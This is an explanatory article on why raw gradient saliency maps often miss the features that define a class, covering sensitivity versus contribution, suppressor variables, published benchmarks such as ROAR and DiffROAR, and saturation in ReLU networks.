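# Why raw gradient saliency maps miss the features that define a class

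## What a raw gradient map shows and what it means to miss a feature

A saliency map is a picture that scores each pixel of an image by its importance to a classifier's output, usually showing high scores as bright pixels. The simplest kind for a neural network uses the raw gradient, also called the vanilla gradient or input gradient, which is the derivative of the network's class score with respect to each pixel, taken at the image itself. A pixel is bright if a small change to it would change the class score a lot. The same calculation works on other inputs, such as numbers that represent the words of a review or the channels of a brain recording. Each input number, whether a pixel or something else, is called a feature.

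Researchers and engineers use these maps to check what a classifier has learned from its training data, for example whether a cancer detector responds to the tumour or to a mark on the scan. A well-known weakness is that the maps often stay dark on the object or word that decided the class, or highlight something irrelevant beside it. Some of these cases are real failures, while others come from misunderstanding what the derivative measures.

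### Class scores and their gradients

A classification network turns an input into one number, called a logit, for each class. Logits can take any value, and a last step called softmax turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The network computes the logits through layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the outputs of units below it, with weights set during training, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. This function is usually ReLU, max(0, x), which keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero.

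Backpropagation applies the chain rule from the output back to the input. It starts with a 1 at the chosen class score. At each weighted sum, it multiplies the backward signal by the weights. At each ReLU, it passes the signal on if the unit's input was positive and sets it to zero otherwise. Take a single unit h = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂) and a class score S = 3h. At the input (2, 1), the unit is on, the score is 9 and the gradient is (6, −3). At the input (1, 4), the unit is off and both derivatives are zero, even though the value of x₂ switched it off. Training uses the same procedure to get derivatives with respect to the weights, while a saliency map keeps the weights fixed and uses derivatives with respect to the pixels.

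### The recipe of 2013 and its first test

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, brought this calculation to large image classifiers. They began from a linear model, S(I) = w·I + b, where the size of each weight gives the importance of its pixel. A deep network is far from linear, but close to a given image I₀ its first-order Taylor expansion is a good stand-in:

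S(I) ≈ S(I₀) + w·(I − I₀), where w is the derivative of S with respect to I at I₀.

One backward pass computes w. For a colour image, w contains three derivatives per pixel, one each for red, green and blue, and the pixel's brightness in the map is the largest of their absolute values. Each published picture is the average of the maps from ten cropped and mirrored versions of the image.

Taking the absolute value discards the sign, so a pixel that would raise the score if it became lighter looks the same as one that would lower it. The Taylor expansion also holds only near I₀. Simonyan and colleagues therefore claimed only that bright pixels are those where the smallest change has the largest effect on the score. They expected these pixels to lie on the object but did not derive this.

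In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) had already defined the explanation of a single prediction as the gradient of the class probability. For classifiers that gave only labels, they fitted a smooth substitute and used its gradient. In their main demonstration, a probabilistic classifier used counts of 142 molecular substructures to predict whether a compound causes mutations. They ranked the substructures by average gradient over 4,512 test compounds. Nine of the ten substructures that chemists already knew to cause mutations ranked near the top, with a mean rank of 19, while the five known to counteract them had a mean rank of 138. Epoxide groups usually make a molecule mutagenic, but not in steroids, and the gradients reflected this exception by falling just below zero there.

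Baehrens and colleagues reported a failure too. At the centre of a cluster of points, where the class probability is at its peak, the gradient is zero in every direction, even if one coordinate alone decides the class. They suggested second derivatives as a way out, and admitted that these do not help where the function is flat. (Later authors came to discuss such flatness under the name of saturation.)

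A competition result made the 2013 method credible. The localisation task of ILSVRC-2013, that year's ImageNet challenge, allowed five guesses at a label and a box for the object in each image. Simonyan and colleagues entered a network trained only on image labels, without any boxes, and its error was 46.4%. The winner, which was trained on boxes, had an error of 29.9%, but the group's own entry from the year before, a purpose-built system with full supervision, had an error of 50.0%.

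Drawing those boxes from the maps took a separate segmentation step. Simonyan and colleagues took the brightest 5% of pixels as samples of the object's colours and the dimmest 30% as samples of the background's. GraphCut, a colour segmentation algorithm, then spread the two regions over the image, and they drew the box around the largest connected piece of foreground. They added this step because a map might capture only the most discriminative part of an object. The 46.4% is therefore evidence that the brightest pixels landed on the object often enough to seed a segmentation, but not that the map covers the object.

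### Sensitivity and contribution

Suppose a linear model computes S = 0.5x₁ + 3x₂ and receives the input (8, 0). The gradients are 0.5 and 3, so a saliency map shows x₂ six times as bright as x₁. But the whole score of 4 comes from x₁, since 0.5 × 8 = 4 and 3 × 0 = 0.

The calculation is correct. The gradient measures sensitivity, which is how much the output would change if a feature changed slightly. The figures 4 and 0 measure contribution, which is how much of the output is due to a feature having its present value instead of a reference value, here zero. If x₂ counts how often the word "superb" occurs in a film review, its gradient is large because adding the word would change the output a lot, but this review doesn't contain the word, so x₂ contributed nothing to the prediction.

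Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) illustrate the same distinction with two investments in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*. Over ten years, one grows by a factor of 1.05 and the other by a factor of 10, so an extra dollar would earn more in the second. But an investor who put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second ends up with $115,000, of which $105,000 came from the first. Ancona and colleagues argue that, in this analogy, the 2013 maps show what an extra dollar would earn, while people who want an explanation usually want to know how much each investment contributed to the total.

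There are two simple ways to estimate contributions. Gradient × input multiplies each derivative by the feature's value, which gives 4 and 0 in the example above. In a linear model this is exact. In a deep network it takes the slope at one point and extrapolates it all the way to zero, which may be a long way. It also gives nothing to any feature whose value is zero, so if zero stands for black, a black pixel never counts, whatever it is part of. (Which reference should stand for absence is a problem of its own, and one that integrated gradients and its relatives have to face.)

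Occlusion masks a region of the image and measures the change in the class score, without using derivatives. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square across an image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. On a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability dropped sharply when the square hid the dog's face, and the network's top label became "tennis ball". On a photograph of a car, the strongest feature in a late layer responded to the lettering on the bodywork, but the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel.

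For a single feature, occlusion is S(x) minus the score with xᵢ set to zero. Ancona and colleagues point out that this equals xᵢ times the average derivative as xᵢ goes from zero to its present value with everything else fixed. Gradient × input is xᵢ times the derivative at the present value, so the two agree when the slope is constant and differ when it is not. The clearest sign that the raw gradient has missed a feature is a large occlusion effect with a gradient of zero, which can happen if the score climbs as xᵢ moves away from zero and then levels off before xᵢ reaches its present value.

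Occlusion is an imperfect standard, though. It needs a separate forward pass for every mask position, and its result depends on the mask's size. In an example from Ancona and colleagues, the main subject stood out only with larger patches. When many pixels carry the same evidence, removing one may barely change the output, even though removing them all changes the predicted class.

### Three standards for a miss

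Whether a map misses the features that define a class depends on the standard used to identify those features. Three standards are in common use, and the same map can miss the features by one standard but not by another.

Under the object standard, the class-defining features are what a person sees as the object. A map for "dog" misses the feature if it is dark on the dog, and it raises a false alarm if it is bright on the lawn. This is easy to measure against outlines or boxes that people have drawn, and the localisation contest used a similar measure. But a network may recognise boats by the water around them. A map that is bright on the water then describes the network accurately but is wrong by the object standard. Ancona and colleagues warn that people are biased towards explanations that match their own expectations, at the expense of methods that may reflect the network more closely.

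The data standard is based on the training data instead of the picture. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) states it formally: a feature may count as important only if it is statistically dependent on the label, so that knowing its value changes the odds of the class. A bright pixel that is independent of the label is then a false alarm. The condition does not catch omissions, because it only restricts which features may count as important, and an entirely black map would satisfy it. Requiring every dependent feature to count as important would make every dark but informative pixel a miss. That would be too harsh, because many pixels can carry the same information and a good classifier may need only a few of them.

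Then there is the network standard, which concerns what this network's output depends on. A map misses if it is dark on a feature whose removal changes the score, and it raises a false alarm if it is bright on something that makes no difference to the score. For a linear model the relevant features are simply those with non-zero weights. For anything more complex Wilming and colleagues decline to give a definition, and one can see why, since hiding a pixel, hiding a patch and taking a derivative all count as ways of finding out what the output depends on and need not agree. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the field, conclude more generally that no attribution method is free of such choices. (An attribution is a score given to a feature for its part in one prediction.)

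The criticism of gradient maps is most serious for features that meet both the data standard and the network standard. In this stricter sense, a class-defining feature is a part of the particular input that carries the evidence for its class and that the network relies on. If a map is dark there, we can't excuse it by saying the network used something else. The object's outline is only a proxy for such features, and a fair one only if we have separate reasons to think the network uses the object.

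### Suppressor variables

A two-variable example from neuroimaging shows that the data standard and the network standard can pick out different features. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) consider two measurement channels. One contains the signal of interest plus a disturbance such as the heartbeat, x₁ = s + d, and the other contains only the disturbance, x₂ = d. The best linear model computes x₁ − x₂ = s, which recovers the signal perfectly. Its weights are (1, −1), so a saliency map shows both channels equally bright at every input. But x₂ on its own carries no information about the class. Statisticians call such a variable a suppressor because it improves the prediction by letting the model cancel noise in another variable.

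The suppressor can even get a larger weight than the feature that carries the signal. In a second example from the same paper, the two classes differ in their average on x₁ but not on x₂, and the noise in the two channels is correlated. The best linear combination gives x₂ twice the weight of x₁, even though the correlation with the class label is 0.04 for x₂ alone, 0.83 for x₁ alone and 0.92 for the combination.

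Suppressors also occur in nonlinear models. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) gives an example with three observed variables, x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, where the class is the sign of s₁s₂. The optimal classifier takes the sign of (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃). Written in terms of the hidden signals s₁ and s₂, the gradient of its smoothed version is (s₂, s₁, s₁ − s₂), up to a common factor. In the negative class, s₁ and s₂ have opposite signs, so the last entry is as large in magnitude as the other two combined, and the suppressor x₃ gets the largest gradient on every input of that class.

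Switching from sensitivity to contribution does not help. In the two-channel example, if the signal is 1 and the disturbance is 5, the input is (6, 5) and the score is 1. Gradient × input gives 6 and −5. Occluding x₂ raises the score from 1 to 6, so its effect is also −5. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives formulas for a version with correlated noise. It reports non-zero importance for the suppressor under the gradient, integrated gradients and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs around one input. It reports the same for pixel flipping, a test that removes features and records the loss in accuracy. Researchers often grade maps by such tests, and a map that highlights x₂ will pass because removing x₂ makes the predictions worse.

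Haufe, Wilming and their co-authors consider highlighting x₂ an error, at least for most of what people want from an explanation. The neuroimaging paper uses the example of a surgeon who must decide where to cut. A large weight on a channel doesn't mean that the brain process shows up there, so a surgeon who went by the weights could remove the wrong tissue. The same weights are fine for a brain-computer interface, where only the output matters. The 2021 paper by Wilming and colleagues describes a disease marker whose normal level differs between men and women, although the disease is equally common in both. A good model uses the patient's sex to correct the marker, but a clinician who sees "sex" highlighted may conclude that sex is a risk factor. Wilming and colleagues also built synthetic images with the same structure, and most of the explanation methods they tested could not tell informative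 pixels from suppressors.

In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) require that a method give a feature significant importance only if the feature is associated with the target. They call this the statistical association property, and they argue that methods without it cannot reliably be used to check models, make discoveries or choose interventions. For example, if a hiring model's map highlights a protected attribute, the model may be discriminating by that attribute or removing its influence from another feature.

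Baehrens and colleagues had already published the opposite view, that a gradient explanation follows the model by definition, whether or not the model is right about the world. On that view the highlight on x₂ is correct, because the model gives x₂ a weight of −1 and predicts badly without it. Haufe and colleagues grant that most attribution methods are meant to find the features a model uses. The two sides therefore agree on the gradient but disagree about what a reader can infer from it.

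The model uses the suppressor x₂ even though, as Haufe and colleagues observe, its output is statistically independent of x₂ in the noise-free case. If the heartbeat gets stronger, both channels rise together and the score does not change, because the gradient's two entries cancel (1 − 1 = 0). A saliency map hides this cancellation because it keeps only the sizes of the entries and drops their signs. The model needs x₂ because it is informative about the class once x₁ is known. If x₂ rises while x₁ stays fixed, the disturbance has gone up and the signal must have gone down by the same amount. The data standard misses this joint information because it tests features one at a time.

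The highlight on x₂ seems best described as a false alarm under the data standard and a correct report under the network standard. Under the object standard, the answer depends on where x₂ lies. Haufe and colleagues suggest that lighting, weather or an object in front of the subject could act as suppressors in photographs. The map does not miss x₁ under any of the three standards, because x₁ keeps its full gradient. Suppressors can therefore explain why a map highlights things that look irrelevant, but not why it would leave the deciding object dark, except in the weak sense that a bright suppressor makes everything else look dimmer once the map is scaled to its maximum.

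Removing suppressors from a map takes information from outside the network. The neuroimaging paper replaces each weight with the covariance between that channel and the model's output. When s and d are independent, this gives x₁ the variance of s and x₂ exactly zero. Gjølbye and colleagues extend the idea to non-linear models with PatternLocal, which applies the same correction to a linear approximation around one input, using training examples from its neighbourhood. In their three-variable example, it gives x₃ zero. However, the derivation assumes that the features are correlated near the input just as they are in the data as a whole, which need not hold in a narrow neighbourhood. In their 2023 analysis, Wilming and colleagues also found that the methods which gave the suppressor exactly zero all used correlations in the training data. Such information is needed because the weights alone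 do not show whether a model with weights (1, −1) is cancelling noise or adding up two independent pieces of evidence.

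## Documented failures in trained networks

### The reflex camera

In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) computed a raw gradient map for a photograph that GoogLeNet had labelled "reflex camera" with a probability of 0.9938. GoogLeNet is a 22-layer network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Most of the map's bright pixels lay to the left of the camera and above it, rather than on the camera or the lens cap beside it, where one would expect them.

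The dark camera in this map has two possible explanations. The network might, oddly, rely on the background, in which case the map is accurate and a useful warning, or it might rely on the camera, in which case the map is misleading. Nobody can tell which from the map alone, because the camera would be dark in either case.

Sundararajan and colleagues therefore blackened the pixels to the left of and above the camera and ran the network again. The label stayed the same and its probability rose slightly, to 0.9966, though it should have fallen if the network had relied on that area. They then computed the gradient for the blackened photograph, and most of the high-gradient pixels still lay outside the camera.

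This is a failure by the network standard. The bright area was a false alarm, since the network did just as well without it. The map also missed whatever supported the label, which had to be in the rest of the photograph, where the map stayed mostly dark on the camera.

This case is only one image. Sundararajan and colleagues report that gradients often failed in the same way on other images, but they give no count. They also don't report what happens when the camera itself is black. The derivative may still be correct as a measure of sensitivity. The probability is already 0.9938 and can barely rise, so the map may show which pixels have the most influence on very small changes, which is a poor guide to why the probability is high.

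The same paper gives a text example using an LSTM, a network that reads a sentence word by word and predicts the next word, trained on the Penn Treebank collection of news text. After "the shareholders claimed more", the model gave "than" a probability of 0.5307. English speakers would credit the word "more" for this prediction. The raw gradient gave "more" a score of −0.0009, which has the wrong sign and is smaller in magnitude than the scores of "claimed" (0.0054) and "shareholders" (−0.0021). Integrated gradients, which add up gradients along a path from a baseline to the input, gave "more" 0.6609 and no other word above 0.19.

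Only integrated gradients are in units of probability, so the two sets of scores can be compared by rank but not by size. The gradient ranked the obvious word third out of four. In a second sentence, the model had to predict the second occurrence of the company name "ual". Integrated gradients ranked the earlier "ual" first among the twelve preceding words, while the gradient ranked it fourth by size, behind "after", "halt" and "news".

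The evidence here is weaker than in the camera case. Sundararajan and colleagues chose the two sentences as illustrations and did not delete "more" to see whether the probability of "than" would fall. The argument depends on our knowledge of English and on the assumption that the model had learned the same pattern. That assumption is safe for "more than" but would not be for a less familiar phrase.

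### Comparing maps with marked objects

Sundararajan and colleagues compared saliency maps with hand-drawn boxes around the objects in 100 ImageNet photographs, measuring the share of each map's total score that fell inside the box. Integrated gradients put a larger share inside the box than the raw gradient did on 82 of the images, and the average difference was 8.4 percentage points.

They picked images at random from those that met two conditions. The boxes had to cover less than two thirds of the picture, since otherwise almost any map would do well, and blacking out the boxed area had to lower the class score significantly. The second condition addresses the usual objection to such tests, that the network may not be using the object at all. On these images the network did use something inside the boxes, so a map that was brightest elsewhere left out evidence that mattered.

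Even with this condition, some of what lay outside the box may have been relevant. On a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, integrated gradients also highlighted the leaf under the insect, and Sundararajan and colleagues accept that such context may contribute to a prediction. The result also shows only that the raw gradient usually did worse than one other method, by a modest margin. It does not measure how much of the raw gradient's brightness was in the wrong place.

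Medical images allow a stricter comparison because experts have marked the disease, and a misleading map could do real harm. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) trained networks to detect pneumonia and pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) in chest X-rays, using only a yes-or-no label for each image. The test sets contained 246 X-rays with pneumothorax, which experts had outlined, and 601 with pneumonia, which experts had marked with boxes.

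One measure Arun and colleagues used was the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random pixel inside the marked area is brighter than a random pixel outside it. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For comparison, they included two other kinds of map. The first was the average of all the marks in the training and validation data, so it was the same for every patient. The second came from networks trained directly on the experts' marks.

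| Map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.697 | 0.787 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.669 | 0.787 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.707 | 0.622 |
| XRAI (scores whole regions) | 0.800 | 0.890 |
| Average of earlier marks | 0.730 | 0.886 |
| Network trained on the marks | 0.874 | 0.947 |

The raw gradient did better than guessing but worse than the average of earlier marks, so a doctor looking for the abnormality would do better with a fixed picture of where it usually is than with a map computed from the patient's own X-ray. Because the marked areas are small, Arun and colleagues preferred a second measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, which penalizes bright pixels in the wrong place more heavily. By that measure too, the raw gradient was significantly worse than the average mask on pneumothorax (p = 0.0279). On pneumonia, the average box beat every method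 except XRAI.

Raw gradient maps from the trained network matched the marks better than maps from a network with random weights, so they contained some information. But they depended heavily on which network produced them. For pneumothorax, Arun and colleagues compared maps from two networks with different architectures and similar accuracy, using an index on which identical pictures score 1 and unrelated ones 0. Raw gradient maps averaged 0.169, the lowest of the eight methods.

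A map could get a low score on this test even if it correctly showed what the network used. A chest tube is a treatment for pneumothorax, so a network can learn to detect the tube, much of which may lie outside the expert's outline. Arun and colleagues raise this problem, and add that low lung volumes and the look of a portable X-ray suggest a patient in hospital, which could make pneumonia more likely. Unlike the ImageNet test, theirs did not check whether hiding the marked area changed the prediction. Their result is strong evidence against using raw gradients to locate disease, but only suggestive evidence about whether the gradients describe the network. They recommend training a network on the experts' marks if the goal is to locate disease.

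### Deleting the brightest pixels

Other tests need no human annotations. They delete a map's brightest pixels, which should lower the class score quickly if the map highlights the pixels that matter. Sundararajan and colleagues ran such a test on 150 randomly chosen images. They blacked out the 5,000 highest-scored pixels, about a tenth of each image, in 50 steps of 100, and recorded the average drop in the score up to each step. The drop was larger when integrated gradients ranked the pixels than when the raw gradient did.

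Deleting pixels by turning them black gives integrated gradients an advantage here. It used a black image as its baseline, so a pixel that is already black gets a score of zero. The raw gradient can rank dark pixels near the top, even though blacking them out changes almost nothing. Some of its 5,000 deletions may therefore have been wasted for a reason that has little to do with how well it finds evidence.

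Sundararajan and colleagues also raise a more general objection: a photograph with thousands of black specks looks like nothing in the training data, so the score may drop because the image is odd and not because the evidence is gone. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning*, report earlier work in which a random ranking did about as well as real attribution methods when the highest-scored pixels were deleted first. They therefore deleted the lowest-scored pixels first, and rated a method higher the longer the output stayed the same. This order instead tests whether the dark parts of a map are unimportant, which is closer to a test for misses than for false alarms.

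Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much accuracy a classifier loses because altered images are unlike those it was trained on. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in every test image with the average colour, an ImageNet classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on images altered the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to classify the images was therefore still there, but the original network could not use it in images of that kind.

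### Removing pixels and retraining

Their remedy was to retrain, in a test called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). It works as follows:

1. Train a network on the original images.
2. Compute a saliency map for every image in the training set and the test set, and rank the pixels of each image by their scores.
3. Replace the top-ranked pixels, say the top 30%, with the average colour.
4. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
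5. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

A lower accuracy in step 5 means a better ranking, because it means that the removed pixels carried information the new network could not find elsewhere. Hooker and colleagues removed 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90% of the pixels and trained five networks for each setting. They used ImageNet, the bird photographs of Birdsnap and the dishes of Food-101. For comparison they included a random ranking and a Sobel filter, which marks edges in the picture and takes no account of the network. The accuracies after removal of the top 90% were as follows, in per cent:

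| Ranking | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pixels removed | 76.68 | 66.65 | 84.54 |
| Random | 63.53 | 38.12 | 68.37 |
| Sobel filter | 65.94 | 44.33 | 69.58 |
| Raw gradient | 66.75 | 56.08 | 78.36 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20 | 60.30 | 80.87 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38 | 59.76 | 75.69 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09 | 12.40 | 8.34 |
| VarGrad | 10.41 | 9.23 | 15.69 |

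The raw gradient did worse than the random ranking on all three datasets and at all five levels of removal. Integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, which are supposed to improve on it, did no better at the 90% level, apart from a small gain for guided backpropagation on Food-101. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, did even worse. On Birdsnap, a network trained without the 90% of pixels that SmoothGrad ranked highest reached 65.02% accuracy, almost as much as with the full images. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, in the last two rows of the table, did far better than all the other rankings. They also use noisy copies of the image, but SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of the gradients and VarGrad takes their variance.

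People often overstate this result by citing it as proof that raw gradients are no better than chance. Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels by the signed gradient, so a pixel with a strongly negative derivative came last, whereas the usual saliency map discards the sign and shows such a pixel as bright. In a supplementary experiment, they squared the gradient before ranking, which gives the same order as taking its absolute value, and the raw gradient then did slightly better than random.

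They also ran the test in reverse, training networks on images that kept only the top-ranked pixels. On Birdsnap, accuracy was 57.51% with the tenth of pixels that had the most positive derivatives, 56.08% with the tenth that had the most negative (those left after removing the top 90% by signed gradient), and about 38% with a random tenth. The same pattern appears on Food-101 (78.82% and 78.36%, against about 68%) and more weakly on ImageNet (67.63% and 66.75%, against about 64%). Pixels with large gradients of either sign were therefore more informative than random ones. This suggests that the signed ranking did badly at 90% removal because it kept the pixels with the most negative derivatives until the end.

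For saliency maps in the usual sense, the raw gradient does slightly better than chance in ROAR. That is still a weak result for a method with access to the whole network, given that the two squared or variance-based methods reduce accuracy to around a tenth.

Retraining also changes what the test measures, because the network in step 5 is not the one that produced the map. Hooker and colleagues argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very probably informative to the original network. If accuracy does not drop, the original network may still have used those pixels, since the new network can learn to use remaining pixels that the original ignored.

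Hooker and colleagues use an artificial example to justify retraining a model after removing features. The example has 16 features, all affected by a strong disturbance, and only four carry the class signal. They ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the 12 uninformative ones at the top, and removed them from the top down. A linear model's accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it didn't fall until 75% of the features were gone and the informative ones started to be removed. They conclude that retraining correctly exposes the bad ranking.

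But the 12 uninformative features are suppressors, like the heartbeat channel in the neuroimaging example, and the original model predicts worse without them. A retrained model can predict from the four informative features alone, because they also contain the disturbance. So the ranking was bad by the data standard but not obviously by the network standard. ROAR mostly applies the data standard. A map that does badly on it has failed to find information that is hard to replace, but may still have found what the network used.

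### Comparing the top of the ranking with the bottom

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, proposed a variant of ROAR that more directly tests the assumption behind saliency maps. The assumption is that pixels with larger gradients matter more for the prediction than pixels with smaller ones. Testing it requires comparing the top-ranked pixels with the bottom-ranked ones, but ROAR measures only the effect of removing the top-ranked pixels.

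Their measure is called DiffROAR. It ranks pixels by the absolute gradient of the predicted class's logit. For a chosen percentage k, one copy of the dataset keeps only the top k% of each image's pixels and sets the rest to zero, and another copy keeps only the bottom k%. A new network learns from each copy, and

DiffROAR(k) = accuracy with the top k% − accuracy with the bottom k%.

If the networks reach 70% accuracy on the top pixels and 60% on the bottom ones, DiffROAR is 10 percentage points. A random ranking gives zero on average. A negative value means the map's dark pixels are better for telling the classes apart than its bright ones.

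Shah and colleagues computed this for values of k from 5% to 100%, averaged over five runs, on four datasets. The results for normally trained networks differ a great deal:

- On SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, DiffROAR was positive at every k below 100%.
- On Fashion MNIST, small grey pictures of clothes, it was about the same as for a random ranking at most values of k.
- On CIFAR-10, small colour photographs in ten classes, and on ImageNet-10, a version of ImageNet with ten broad classes, it was negative whenever k was below about 40%.

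Shah and colleagues used simple networks with two hidden layers for the first two datasets and ResNets, a standard design for photographs, for the last two, so it is hard to say whether the images or the networks made the difference. The negative results held when they changed the architecture and settings used for retraining, and when they took the gradient of the training loss instead of the logit. Without retraining, the results were similar but less consistent. Adversarially trained networks, which resist small changes designed to cause errors, gave positive values on all four datasets.

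A negative DiffROAR is a more serious finding than a poor ROAR score, because a map that is merely noisy should score near zero. A negative value means the map tends to rank useful pixels below less useful ones.

Shah and colleagues' finding that raw gradients actively avoid informative pixels fits poorly with the figures from Hooker and colleagues. On the full ImageNet, networks trained on the tenth of pixels with the most positive gradients did better than networks trained on a random tenth. Networks trained on the pixels left after removal by squared gradient did slightly worse than those trained on the pixels left after random removal. These results suggest that DiffROAR should be positive. The experiments differ in the number of classes, the size of the network and the value that replaces a removed pixel, and any of these might explain the disagreement. Until someone runs both tests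 on the same networks, the claim should be limited to the datasets on which Shah and colleagues observed the effect.

### Redundant pixels and revealing masks

Even with retraining, removing pixels does not always remove information. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, so a network can predict a missing pixel from the ones around it. This is presumably why a classifier can reach 63.53% accuracy on ImageNet with nine tenths of the pixels gone. If a map correctly marks a speckled half of the pixels on a bird's head, the other half may be enough to recognise the bird, and the test then doesn't count the marked pixels as important.

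In ROAR experiments on CIFAR-10 and Birdsnap, Khakzar and colleagues removed the half of the pixels that the raw gradient ranked highest. The main object was still recognisable, both to the eye and to the retrained network. Grad-CAM, which computes a coarse map from a late layer and enlarges it to the size of the image, covered the object completely and did much better. The researchers attribute part of Grad-CAM's advantage to the smoothness of its maps. Their own method, which takes the gradient after deleting the units that matter least for the image, produced maps that were finer than Grad-CAM's but grainy, and they suggest that the gaps left the network enough of the object to learn from.

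In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, revised for a 2026 workshop), Song, Cha and Seo measured how much the shape of the removed area affects a retrained network's accuracy. They first removed pixels from bird photographs, either scattered at random or in a single rectangle at a random position, using no information about any network. With half of the image removed, a retrained network reached 70.99% accuracy in the scattered case and 28.15% in the rectangular one. With 90% removed, the figures were 61.95% and 5.33%.

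A random rectangle gets an excellent ROAR score. Its 5.33% is even lower than the 12.40% that SmoothGrad-Squared reached on Birdsnap, although the datasets and training differ, so the two numbers are not strictly comparable. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels spread more widely over the image. Some of the large advantage of these two methods may come from removing compact areas rather than from identifying more accurately which pixels the network uses.

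Song and colleagues then blurred real attribution maps, including raw gradients, before running the ROAR test. Blurring uses only the map itself, so it cannot add information about the network and should not make the map a better explanation. Yet it improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons across three datasets, nine kinds of map and three levels of removal. Replacing each value with the largest one nearby, which also makes a map blotchier, improved the score in 74 of 81. Across the unaltered maps, a simple measure of graininess accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in accuracy, depending on the dataset and the level of removal.

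They also give a small example in which a map scores better by losing all its information about the model. Each input is two random bits, and the label always equals the first. One map marks whichever bit the model treats as important, which is sometimes the first and sometimes the second. Another map always marks the first bit, whatever the model does. Removing the bit marked by the second map always removes the information about the label, while removing the bit marked by the first map does so only half the time, so the second map scores higher. The same thing can happen with a network trained on real photographs whenever a map's shape suits the data.

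This bias works against raw gradient maps because they are among the grainiest. But the signed gradient did worse than even scattered random pixels, which are about as grainy as a mask can be, so the sign explains that result better than graininess does. The bias matters more for the squared gradient's small advantage over random pixels, which a slightly more clumped pattern could produce without any better choice of pixels.

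The shape of a mask can also help a retrained network classify images. Suppose a map marks exactly the pixels of a giraffe, and the test replaces them with grey. The image now has a grey hole in the shape of a giraffe. A new network trained on such images can learn the outlines of the holes and classify the images almost as well as before, so a perfect map gets a terrible score. Rong and colleagues, whom Song and colleagues credit with identifying this leak in 2022, proposed a corrected test, ROAD (RemOve And Debias), to reduce it. Blurred maps still tend to score better under ROAD. In experiments by Song and colleagues, blurring improved the ROAD score in 78 of 81 comparisons.

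DiffROAR may have the same leak. If a map correctly ranks the object's pixels highest, the copy of the dataset that keeps the bottom-ranked pixels will contain background with an object-shaped gap, and a network could use the gap to identify the class. That would lower DiffROAR for maps that should score high. Shah and colleagues don't report a test that separates this effect from a real failure of the gradient, so the leak could partly explain their negative values on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10.

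Nobody knows which pixels a network uses in ordinary photographs, so all of these tests rely on inference. Shah and colleagues regard this as the main weakness of ROAR and similar tests, so they built BlockMNIST, a set of artificial images in which the part that determines the class is known in advance.

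## Saturation: when the deciding feature has a gradient near zero

For a function small enough to work out by hand, we know exactly which features the output depends on, so we can check whether the raw gradient identifies them. Sometimes it doesn't, because the function has saturated, meaning it has flattened out near the input. The features that raised the score have raised it as far as it will go, so a small change to any of them makes no further difference.

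### Two flat functions

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use a network with one input and one ReLU:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises with a slope of 1 until x = 1, where the ReLU switches off, and stays at 1 for all larger x. At the input x = 2, the score is therefore 1 and the gradient is 0, so gradient × input is also 0. Yet occlusion would show that the whole score is due to x, because setting x to zero lowers the score to 0.

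Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, describe a network with two inputs on which occlusion fails as well. Its output is y = min(1, a + b), computed in two steps:

h = ReLU(1 − a − b), then y = 1 − h.

At a = b = 1, the ReLU receives −1, so h = 0 and y = 1. Both gradients are zero because the ReLU is off. If we mask a by setting it to zero, the ReLU receives 1 − 0 − 1 = 0, so h and y don't change. Masking b alone has the same result. Masking both gives h = 1 and y = 0.

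The network works like a logical OR, as would a classifier that could recognise a dog from either ear. Because one ear is enough, slightly changing or completely removing the other doesn't affect the score, so both ears stay dark in saliency and occlusion maps.

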